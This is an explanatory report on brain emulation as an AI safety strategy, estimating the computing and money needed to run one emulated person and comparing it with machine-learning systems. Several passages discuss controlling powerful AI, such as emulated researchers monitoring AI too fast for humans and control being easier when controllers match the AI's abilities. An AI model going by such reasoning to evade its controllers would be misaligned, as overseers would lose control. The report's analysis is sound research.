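# The computing cost of brain emulation and whether emulation-first AI safety strategies could compete

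## What is an emulation-first safety strategy, and why does its computing cost matter?

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. Since at least 2009, a small group of researchers concerned with the dangers of AI has argued that emulations could offer a safer route to very powerful AI than the machine-learning systems companies train today. They reason that an emulation would start with a person's motivations, whereas developers can't reliably check what motivations training has produced in a machine-learning system. An emulation-first strategy is a plan to have human emulations, rather than machine-learning systems, do or direct the work that transforms the world.

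The obvious drawback is the amount of computing required. A brain emulation has to track billions of neurons and the far more numerous connections between them, whether or not the task needs them. Machine-learning systems don't have to do this, so an emulation may need orders of magnitude more computing to do the same work. If no developer can afford that while rivals use the cheaper technology, the strategy fails even if its reasoning about motivation is sound.

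### What makes a model an emulation

The safety argument depends on a technical sense of "emulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means that works. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

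Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would find the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model's faithfulness as separate from whether it is an emulation, and researchers have to measure that faithfulness against the living brain. They count a model as "whole brain" once it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons.

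Scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it. Technicians chemically fix the dead tissue, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that set the strength of each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses, preserves molecular labels, which recovers some of this information. Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

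Modelling turns the map into equations. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, among the simplest choices, adds up incoming signals, lets the total drain away over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. Hodgkin–Huxley models simulate the ion channels in the cell membrane and need much more computing. Modelled synapses can have fixed strengths or change with use, as real ones do when an animal learns. Modellers tune the unknown quantities until the model reproduces recordings from living brains. They then test it on recordings they held back, or connect it to a virtual body and observe its behaviour.

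Running the model means updating all of those neurons and synapses moment by moment and carrying the signals between them. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second, but speed is only part of what the model requires. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need around 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single high-end chip can supply. It would also need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times the 288 gigabytes on the largest chip they consider. At mammalian scale, they identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of arithmetic speed.

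### The argument from inherited motives

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made the case for an emulation-first strategy in a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. They gave it at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) later released the recording. They argued that an intelligent agent rearranges the world to suit its goals, that greater intelligence permits deeper rearrangement, and that most large-scale rearrangements would kill us. Values differ starkly even among animals, and the range of values a machine could have is much wider. They therefore compared designing a powerful AI that would leave human arrangements intact to threading a needle.

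The standard classification of ways to give a machine acceptable goals comes from the philosopher Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists four. Developers could write the goals down directly, build a system with deliberately modest ambitions, or specify a procedure by which the system works out what it ought to value. These three require somebody to get a specification or a training process right. The fourth, augmentation, starts with a mind that already has acceptable motivations and makes it more intelligent. A brain emulation is a natural candidate because developers could copy a kind and loyal person without having to define kindness or loyalty.

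An emulation-first safety strategy depends on the distinction between emulation and simulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue among researchers organised by the LessWrong user jacobjacob, discusses the shortcut of training a large neural network to predict brain activity, much as language models predict words. The participants doubted that the result would be safe, because the network could match all the recorded data while working differently from the brain inside, and then behave unpredictably in situations the data didn't cover. A model built from the brain's physical structure gives stronger evidence of how it will behave in new situations, because its makers derive its behaviour from the mechanism that produces it in the person and don't have to assume that a pattern in the data will continue.

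An emulation project would still have to choose whom to copy. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wanted the first widely deployed emulations to be mentally stable, humane in their moral sentiments, and loyal to the existing order or the human population. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, noted that psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could select candidates and design institutions around them before the technology arrived. This isn't possible for an AI whose character is still unknown. Operators could also restart a copy from the same saved state, test it repeatedly, and confine it to a narrow role, although Salamon and Shulman conceded that moral objections might rule this out.

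Emulations would inherit both good and bad human motives, and the strategy's proponents knew this. When Salamon told the AGI-11 audience that emulations share our values, the slide showed soldiers marching. Salamon also raised the possibility of a government resetting its emulations to a saved copy whenever their loyalty drifts. Bostrom doubted that human nature is a desirable template, and suspected that an emulation good enough to be economically useful might still be too crude to keep the original person's values. The remaining argument for the strategy is that, although a carefully chosen person may betray a trust, people have long experience of how other people do that and very little of how an alien mind would.

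### Bostrom's second transition

Emulations would not solve the problem of AI, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Salamon and Shulman therefore described a world with emulations as an unstable, transitional stage. They thought that passing through it would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, but they were much less sure that anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them also speeds up brain-like AI.

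Bostrom discusses the same difficulty in *Superintelligence* as a second transition. If emulations arrive before AI, their arrival causes one upheaval, and another may follow when somebody, quite possibly an emulation, builds AI from scratch. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises Bostrom's reasons for hoping that the later upheaval would go better than it would have without emulations. It should be less explosive, because the new AI would enter a world already full of fast digital minds. The AI is probably easier to control when its controllers' abilities are closer to its own. The group leading in emulation would also have a longer lead, which it could use to develop AI without being rushed.

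Bostrom weighed this against the danger that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI, systems that borrow the brain's principles without copying any person. These could have human-like abilities without inheriting human values. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear once the risk of the second is added. On this analysis, the case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that unaided humans will solve the control problem and who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway.

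### From a conference talk to a fruit fly

Salamon reported that, in an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority thought emulation would offer a safer route to AGI. The emulation-first strategy remained mostly a thought experiment for more than a decade afterwards because emulation looked so distant.

Fast progress in machine learning revived interest in this strategy. In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to matter. According to the Foresight Institute's report on the meeting, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy's viability depends on whether AGI arrives extremely soon, whether emulation can be greatly accelerated, and whether accelerating it would create new dangers. At the workshop, David "davidad" Dalrymple presented a plan for producing human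 emulations, or "uploads". It combined expansion microscopy, AI to fill in missing parameters, and experiments on organoids, which are small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

Emulation would require enormous funding. The dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* estimates the cost of imaging a human central nervous system, which occupies about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding the tissue by a factor of 11 in each direction would increase its volume to 1.9 cubic metres. One light-sheet microscope images about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, costing $120 billion at $200,000 each. X-ray imaging at particle accelerators might cost only about $3 billion, but it can distinguish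 few molecular labels, so it would work only if the shape and size of a synapse reveal enough about the molecules in it.

Safety has since become one of several arguments for brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment with human values alongside basic neuroscience and the testing of medical treatments. The company Eon Systems has made a bolder case. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced on 8 March that Eon had used a fly's connectome to control a simulated fly body. He added that a high-fidelity human upload should run faster than real time, so that one second of emulated thought takes less than one second on the clock. It should also "keep up with AI" and be "most importantly aligned", with the person's own values, memories and moral intuitions. The announcement includes no estimate of the computing cost of keeping up.

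### Three versions of the strategy

The proposals share a premise and differ a good deal in what they ask of the emulations.

In the most ambitious version, emulations are the first transformative AI, and copies of people take over research and much of the economy before machine-learning systems can. The economist Robin Hanson described such a world to the Foresight Institute workshop, in which most emulations are copies of the most productive humans and work long hours for subsistence wages. Such competition is itself a safety problem. Salamon and Shulman warned that a competitive market could erode values as employers learned to separate useful skills from the rest of the personality.

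A narrower version uses emulations as trusted researchers. Dalrymple's proposal attracted jacobjacob because it would run safety researchers faster, whereas other plans try to slow AI down or make those researchers more productive. The copies would work on alignment or monitor AI systems that are too fast for biological humans to follow, and the rest of the economy could carry on as before. The emulations would need to learn as they worked. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the possibility that if the software lacked rules for how synapses change, an upload would resemble the amnesiac patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such a copy would be of limited use on a research problem that takes years.

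Gradual enhancement applies Bostrom's augmentation to an emulation. Developers would start with a faithful copy of a trustworthy person and improve it until it is superintelligent. Emulations suit this approach because an experimenter can try a variation, keep a backup and copy whatever works. But it is hard to know what kind of person will result. Salamon and Shulman cautioned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman, and *Superintelligence 14*, another guide from the same reading group, lists the likely motivations of drastically augmented emulations as a subject that still needs investigation.

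### Compute overhead and the safety tax

Compute overhead is how many times more computing, or spending on computing, an emulation needs than a machine-learning system doing the same work. Suppose a machine-learning system uses $1 of computing to produce an analysis. At an overhead of 1,000, the same analysis by an emulation costs $1,000, so a fixed budget buys a thousandth as many.

The overhead is part of the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is all the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to build a safer system. For an emulation project, the tax also includes the scan and the years of neuroscience that must come first. Those are mostly one-time costs that the project can spread over every copy it runs, whereas the overhead recurs with every hour of work.

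A high tax can defeat a safe technology in two ways. First, developers may never choose it, because customers and investors prefer the cheaper product or because each developer fears that a rival will build it. Salamon and Shulman argued more generally that arms races reward competitors for dropping safety in favour of speed. Second, a careful developer may choose the safe technology but lose its lead before finishing its safety work, because rivals get far more research for the same spending.

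Jacob Cannell told the Foresight Institute workshop that the total cost of emulation must be no higher than the cost of AGI. That is about right for emulations that have to compete in an open market, but too strict for a research staff. A government or a wealthy laboratory might pay a large premium for a few hundred people it could trust, much as states pay for other kinds of security. The strategy would then depend on the total bill and how long the payer could keep ahead. Enhancement falls between these two cases because its early stages need a sponsor, while its later stages might reduce the overhead but would move further from the brain that justified the project.

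The early proposals hardly faced this problem, because they assumed plentiful hardware. Salamon and Shulman expected that software might be the bottleneck, with computers accumulating until somebody worked out how to run a mind on them. They said emulations could turn a four-year lead into thousands of years of thinking time, but explicitly on the condition that there was a lot of hardware to run them on. Shulman likewise said the emulated population could grow rapidly if computation was abundant. The same chips are now valuable for machine learning, so using them for emulations leaves fewer for machine-learning systems.

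Bostrom saw a possible benefit in inefficient emulations. If emulations needed a lot of computing, they would have less spare hardware to expand into, so the transition might be slower and people would have longer to respond. This argument assumes that emulations are the only powerful digital minds. If rivals have machine learning, inefficiency slows down only the people who chose emulation.

### How far the science has come

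All cost figures for emulating a human brain are projections. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on that goal. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece of brain is one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording neural activity is less advanced than mapping. No team has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and doing so for whole mammalian brains will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

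Eon's virtual fly shows how much a present-day brain model leaves out. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a network of about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The model produces a few behaviours, including feeding and grooming, but lacks learning, hormones and most internal states such as hunger. The team chose by hand how the activity of a few neurons would steer the body, and separately trained controllers turn those commands into leg movements. Fly-like behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a fly-like brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a neural network based on a worm's connectome can also drive a virtual fly's body.

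Computer scientists have used large clusters of chips to simulate networks approaching the human brain in scale, with simplified neurons and wiring that was not copied from any individual's brain. These simulations show how much computing a network of a given size and simplicity requires, but not how much it would take to emulate a person, because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy would have to include.

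## How much computing would one emulated person need?

Running one emulated person in real time would probably take tens of thousands of Nvidia H100s, the AI chip researchers commonly use for comparison. The most detailed public estimate is 10,000 to 40,000. That range depends on guesses about how much biological detail a faithful copy needs, and the number could be several times higher if more detail is needed.

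### How detail sets the cost

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units would need about 10^15 FLOP/s. Modelling each neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, would take about 10^18, and modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's membrane and branches about 10^22. Tracking how protein complexes are distributed inside every cell would take 10^30. Zanichelli and colleagues still cite this spread of 15 orders of magnitude, and a similar one for storage, because researchers don't yet know which details matter. They do rule out simulating individual atoms, because such simulations cover a few microseconds at most and an ion channel can take milliseconds to open.

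The neuron models that people use need much less computation than the upper levels of the roadmap. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which includes explicit ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments so that its branches can have different voltages, but each compartment adds computation. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though highly detailed models could need hundreds.

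Zanichelli and colleagues work out two reference scenarios. The simple one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose current rises and fades after each spike. The detailed one has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a synapse has a limited stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. Both scenarios leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once, and the lasting synaptic changes that store memories.

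The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by the LessWrong user djbinder, takes the detailed scenario as its starting point and uses the cost per neuron and per synapse in the report's data files. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. The arithmetic is:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
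- Total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 14 exaFLOP/s

The synapses account for 98 percent of this computing. Each one needs only 8 operations per step, but there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

These inputs are fairly plausible. The neuron figure is 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, which is within the normal range for a Hodgkin–Huxley model. The total also agrees with the rounded figures for a human brain in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' (2025) online summary of their report: about 10 exaFLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

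The least certain input is the number of synapses, which the same summary lists as still to be determined. A total of 170 trillion, or an average of 2,000 per neuron, is plausible even though a typical cortical neuron may have 10,000, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where the great majority are tiny cells with very few inputs. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, which at 10,000 synapses each would have about 160 trillion between them. Any error in the total would change the memory requirement almost in proportion.

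### From operations to chips

An H100 can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s requires about 209,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues were more optimistic. They compared the requirement with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose 100,000 H100s have a theoretical peak of 100 exaFLOP/s, and judged a human emulation to be within reach. But the chips reach that peak only on their tensor cores, which are specialised for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. As djbinder points out, a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so a simulation has to use the ordinary cores, which are about a fifteenth as fast.

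The memory requirement gives a lower chip count. At 16 bytes per synapse, the current state of 170 trillion synapses fills 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 34,000 chips could hold it.

Memory bandwidth gives by far the highest. Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. In the simplest kind of simulation, which engineers call clock-driven, the chips fetch and update every synapse at every step:

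170 trillion synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 steps per second = 27 exabytes per second

An exabyte is 1 million terabytes. An H100 can fetch about 3 terabytes per second, so this would take 9 million chips, not counting the traffic from writing results back. Memory traffic is the bottleneck because each synapse needs so little arithmetic. An H100 could do about 22 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but a synapse update does only 8 operations on 16 bytes, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle about 98 percent of the time. djbinder assumes, without deriving the factor, that reusing data on the chip could cut the traffic tenfold, and settles on 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips.

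The 100,000 chips in Colossus have 8 petabytes of memory, about three times what the detailed scenario needs. Their combined bandwidth is about 300 petabytes per second, a ninetieth of what the scenario requires. The cluster could therefore hold the model but would run it at about 1/90 of real time, or 1/9 with djbinder's tenfold saving.

Faster chips will help less than their peak arithmetic speeds suggest. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that is about 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links. They add that spending on large-scale machine learning has produced mature software for spreading work over many chips, whereas computational neuroscience has only recently begun to use GPUs (graphics processors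 such as the H100) on a large scale.

### Adding long-term learning

The brain in the detailed scenario can't form new memories. djbinder expects such a copy to behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes, so an estimate for emulated researchers has to include long-term plasticity, the changes in synapses that last for hours or longer.

Most forms of plasticity add little arithmetic. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. The computer needs to calculate this only when spikes occur. At one spike per second and 100 operations per spike, the whole brain would need about 10^16 FLOP/s, which is negligible compared with 10^19. Synapses form and disappear so slowly that simulating these changes once a second would be more than enough.

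In some models, the strength of a synapse depends on its calcium level, which changes continuously. djbinder's central guess is that tracking calcium doubles the total arithmetic, to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, although the factor could be closer to five if the simulation has to follow calcium at millisecond resolution.

Plasticity also doubles the memory, to 32 bytes per synapse and about 5 petabytes in all. The emulation has to store a record of each synapse's recent spikes, its calcium level and markers for changes in progress. These figures are a guess, because nobody has worked out the biology. If the real update rules depend on more molecules than present models include, each synapse would need more memory.

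### Leaving idle synapses alone

The largest saving comes from event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Cortical neurons fire about 1 to 5 times per second on average, so in a clock-driven simulation with 10,000 ticks per second, at least 99.9 percent of synapse updates have no spike to process. Between spikes, the variables in a Tsodyks–Markram synapse decay along a known exponential curve, so the computer can calculate their values directly when the next spike arrives, without stepping through the ticks in between.

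One such update takes about 100 operations. At one spike per second, a synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. At three spikes per second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

The saving for the whole brain is much smaller. The voltage in each neuron's compartments changes all the time, so simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, however rarely they fire. That was 2 percent of the original total and is now most of what remains. Even if the software worked perfectly, the total would fall only about 44-fold.

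Software on real chips would not achieve the full theoretical speedup. When a neuron fires, the synapses it reaches are scattered across memory, and GPUs are slow at scattered access. djbinder cites tests of one simulation package in which this slowed the simulation by a factor of about three. Many spikes also have to travel to other chips, which might slow it by another factor of two to five. djbinder estimates a realised speedup of 10 to 50 times and considers the lower end more defensible. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from event-driven methods, but they warn that the savings shrink in densely connected networks with many spikes, and that most GPU software doesn't yet support these methods.

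The result can be roughly checked against Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which gives 1 to 10 million operations per second as typical for a digital neuron and its synapses. The detailed scenario needs about 160 million per neuron in its clock-driven version and about 4 million, before overheads, in its event-driven version.

Event-driven simulation also greatly reduces memory traffic, because the chips no longer fetch every synapse at every step. It doesn't reduce the memory capacity needed, since even a synapse that hasn't fired for an hour has to be stored. The rest of djbinder's estimate depends on how many chips it takes to hold all the synapses.

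### Getting down to 20,000 chips

Lower precision helps a little. Storing numbers in 16 bits, which keeps about three decimal digits, doubles the speed of the arithmetic. It cuts memory by less than half, because the record of which neuron each synapse connects to still needs 32 bits. djbinder estimates that the total falls from about 5 petabytes to 3.5, which would fill about 44,000 H100s. According to the appendix, the slowly changing plasticity variables may need to stay at 32 bits. In that case the total is about 4.5 petabytes and 56,000 chips, which is above the top of the published range.

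The remaining step is to prune weak synapses. Most synapses in a brain are weak and a few are very strong, so a simulation might delete the weakest 50 to 90 percent and keep most of the synapses' combined effect. That would cut memory use by a factor of 2 to 10. As djbinder acknowledges, nobody has validated this in a biophysical brain simulation.

The estimate develops as follows:

| Stage | Memory | H100-equivalents | What sets the number |
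|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed scenario, clock-driven | 2.7 petabytes | 400,000–1,000,000 | Memory bandwidth |
| With long-term plasticity | about 5 petabytes | about 1,000,000 | Memory bandwidth |
| With event-driven updates and 16-bit numbers | about 3.5 petabytes | about 40,000 | Memory capacity |
| With moderate pruning (central case) | about 2 petabytes | about 20,000 | Memory capacity |
| With aggressive pruning (optimistic case) | about 1 petabyte | about 10,000 | Memory capacity |

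The central figure of 20,000 chips therefore assumes that an emulation can lose nearly half of its memory contents to pruning and still be the same person. It is also rounded down, since 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 chips. The explanation in the memo's main text is misleading because it attributes the range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips to the need to store 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500.

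djbinder describes the appendices, which contain this derivation, as mostly written by Anthropic's AI model Claude, so the arithmetic deserves checking. The starting figures match the report. One later step seems to count the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, by halving the number of operations and then also doubling the speed of the chip. The arithmetic in the central case should therefore need about 10,000 chips and not 5,000. This doesn't change the conclusion, because memory capacity demands more chips than that anyway.

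The claim that bandwidth no longer matters is less well supported. At one spike per neuron per second, the synapses generate about 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second. Scattered access achieves only 10 to 30 percent of a chip's rated bandwidth, so the fleet would need a total rated bandwidth of 36 to 110 petabytes per second. 20,000 H100s have 60 petabytes per second. At three spikes per second, the required bandwidth triples. Moderate pruning would reduce it, but not by enough to leave a comfortable margin.

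Reading every neuron's state at each step adds another 69 petabytes per second of memory traffic, because each neuron takes 80 bytes (five compartments with four 32-bit variables each). Software could avoid much of this by computing several steps each time it loads a neuron. Still, a fleet just large enough to hold the model might not be able to run it in real time.

For these reasons, 40,000 H100s is a better estimate than 20,000 for an emulation that learns and keeps all its synapses. djbinder's estimate that it takes about 100 bits to specify a synapse (what it connects, where and how strongly) also supports the higher number. At that rate, the whole brain's wiring takes up about 2 petabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 26,000 H100s before adding any of the variables that change as the brain runs.

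All these figures assume that five compartments per neuron are enough. With 200 compartments, the neurons alone would need about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and event-driven methods can't reduce that. Even with 16-bit arithmetic, this would take more than 90,000 H100s, and arithmetic would again be the limit. A simpler neuron model would save much less than the extra compartments would add, because the synapses take up nearly all the memory. The biggest reductions would have to come from not simulating the brain's mechanism at all. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that doing the brain's work would take about 10^15 FLOP/s if any method were allowed.

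The estimates also cover only running a finished model. Researchers must first fit the model to recordings from real brains, and Schons notes that a detailed model of a single neuron can have 50,000 adjustable parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate how much computing this fitting would take, because it varies so much with the model and the data.

### The largest simulations so far

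Nobody has run the detailed scenario at human scale. The nearest thing is a much simpler network of the same size, with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which Lu, Du and colleagues simulated on 14,012 GPUs (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). They based the wiring on brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, the Fudan University mathematician behind the project. The scans show how strongly regions are connected but not which neuron connects to which, so the team assigned the individual connections at random.

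Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times per second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times per second and 119 seconds at 30. People usually quote the slowdown at the highest firing rate, rounded to 120. Real cortical neurons fire less often than in any of these simulations, so 65 is the fairer figure.

Naively multiplying the number of chips by the slowdown gives about 1.7 million GPUs for real time at the highest firing rate and about 900,000 at the lowest, far more than djbinder's 20,000.

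But the GPUs in that cluster were much weaker than H100s. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the same simulator, lists 16 gigabytes of memory and 1 terabyte per second of bandwidth per GPU. The whole cluster had as much memory as 2,800 H100s and as much bandwidth as about 4,700. Measured by bandwidth, the 1.7 million GPUs are equivalent to about 560,000 H100s, and the 900,000 to about 300,000.

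Multiplying also works only if twice as many chips would run the model twice as fast. The chips have to exchange spikes after every step, and spreading the same neurons over more chips sends more of those spikes across the links between them, so at some point extra chips stop helping. The cluster may already have been limited in this way. Reading all of a GPU's memory once takes 16 milliseconds, so doing that for every 1-millisecond step would have slowed the simulation only 16-fold. The rest of the delay must have come from inefficient memory access, the links or unevenly shared work. Lu and colleagues mention all three, while Schons attributes the slowdown to the links. If the links were the main problem, improving them would increase speed more than using a hundred times as many chips.

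The timings are also a reason to doubt the larger savings from event-driven methods. Raising the firing rate more than fourfold less than doubled the running time. A straight line fitted to the three results suggests that about 49 of the 65 seconds did not depend on the number of spikes. Different software might reduce that fixed time, but on this system lower firing rates would hardly have shortened the run.

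A faithful emulation would need more computing than the Fudan model for other reasons too. The Fudan model had a little over a quarter of the 170 trillion synapses in djbinder's estimate. It left out learning and the time signals take to travel between neurons, and it advanced in steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than those in the detailed scenario. Within one simulated second, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5 percent from those computed with much finer steps, and the errors grew in longer runs. Lu and colleagues considered this error acceptable for matching brain scans, which is a far lower standard than reproducing a person's thoughts.

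More recent work has improved scale, detail and speed, but not all in the same simulation. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator for the LineShine supercomputer at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Fudan run and nearly 60 percent of the human total. The same paper describes a more detailed simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 computing nodes. That is about 62 neurons per node, compared with 4.3 million per chip in djbinder's central case. A Fugaku node is much less powerful than an H100, and the two neuron models may differ a good deal, but the gap is nearly 70,000-fold.

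djbinder says that no published benchmark covers the delivery of spikes between tens of thousands of GPUs, and calls this the biggest unknown in the event-driven estimate. The Fudan run is some evidence at the bottom of that range, and *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) deals with networks spread over somewhat fewer chips. Neither settles how well event-driven synapses of the detailed kind would perform on 20,000 or 40,000.

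The fastest simulations are of very small networks. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system, neuroAIx, that ran a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. The accelerators in the paper's title keep their data in memory on the processor, beside the arithmetic circuits, which directly addresses the bandwidth problem. But each chip's memory holds far less than the 80 gigabytes attached to an H100, so storing several petabytes would take many more of these chips than H100s.

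## How much more would an emulation's work cost than a machine-learning system's?

An hour of one person's emulated thought would cost about $40,000 if it took 20,000 H100s, each rented at $2 an hour. It would cost $80,000 with the 40,000 chips that a copy would probably need to keep all its synapses. The ratio of this cost to a machine-learning system's depends heavily on the work. For the kind of research AI companies do, the ratio today is probably between 10 and 1,000. For routine writing, it can be much higher. The ratio is growing several-fold a year because machine-learning systems are getting cheaper much faster than chips are.

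These ratios are in money because operation counts for the two kinds of system are not strictly comparable. An emulation needs most of its chips for their memory, while a language model makes heavy use of their fast matrix circuits. The rental price is only a rough guide to what a large developer would pay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000. Over four years of constant use, that is 74 cents an hour, before servers, networking and electricity. A developer that owned its chips might therefore pay less than $2 an hour. Emulations would then be cheaper relative to people, but not relative to machine learning, which would get the same discount.

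### Comparison with a human professional

The memo behind the 20,000-chip estimate compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs about $200 an hour. An emulation running in real time would cost 200 times as much, or about $40,000 an hour. If the same chips could run it at five times real time, each hour of rental would produce five hours of work, so an hour of work would cost $8,000, 40 times the professional's rate.

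The lower ratio is optimistic, since 20,000 chips might not run an emulation even in real time, and with 40,000 chips the real-time ratio is 400. The comparison also counts only working hours. Sleep helps the brain retain memories, so a faithful copy would presumably need it, and eight hours of simulated sleep for every eight hours of work would double the cost. The operators could instead restart a rested copy from the same saved state every morning, but it would remember nothing from the day before.

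Human wages also give a rough lower limit on how much more an emulation's work would cost than a machine-learning system's. AI can transform the economy only if its cognitive work costs little more than human work, since otherwise employers would keep hiring people. An emulation would therefore cost at least tens of times as much as any AI that transformed the economy. This estimate doesn't depend on a forecast of AI prices, but it does depend on the AI being able to do the work.

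It also assumes the copied person is replaceable. If a project wants more hours from a particular researcher who already works full time, it can't hire a second one at any wage, so the premium would buy something the labour market doesn't offer.

### The price of a 2,000-word memo

The ratio is much larger when the comparison uses the price of generating text. A language model needs about 3,000 output tokens (word fragments) to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that took three hours to write the same memo would cost $120,000, or 1.3 to 4 million times as much.

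This ratio is a poor guide to the cost of real work. By the same arithmetic, a professional who charges $600 for those three hours costs 7,000 to 20,000 times as much as the model, yet organisations still pay people to write memos. The 3,000 tokens cover only the final text. To do the job well, the model may also need to read documents, reason at length and discard several drafts. If that took a hundred times as many tokens, the model would cost $3 to $9 and the emulation would cost 13,000 to 40,000 times as much.

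Quality can matter more than the number of tokens. Suppose a professional has to spend an hour correcting the model's memo before it can be used. This adds $200 and lowers the ratio to just under 600. Nearly all of the memo's total cost is then human labour, so cheaper tokens would hardly reduce it.

### Running models on the same chips

Another comparison is how many copies of a language model could run on the emulation's chips. A frontier model takes 8 to 16 H100s, so 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If the leading models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each, the number falls to 200. An advantage of this comparison is that it doesn't depend on AI companies' prices.

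However, it understates how many users the chips could serve, because each instance can work for many people at once. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve many conversations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster providing conversations for a hundred virtual friends. At a hundred conversations per instance, the emulation's chips could support 125,000 to 250,000 conversations, or 20,000 with the larger future models. Emulations can't share memory so easily, because each person has different synapses, and even two copies of the same person would diverge as they learned.

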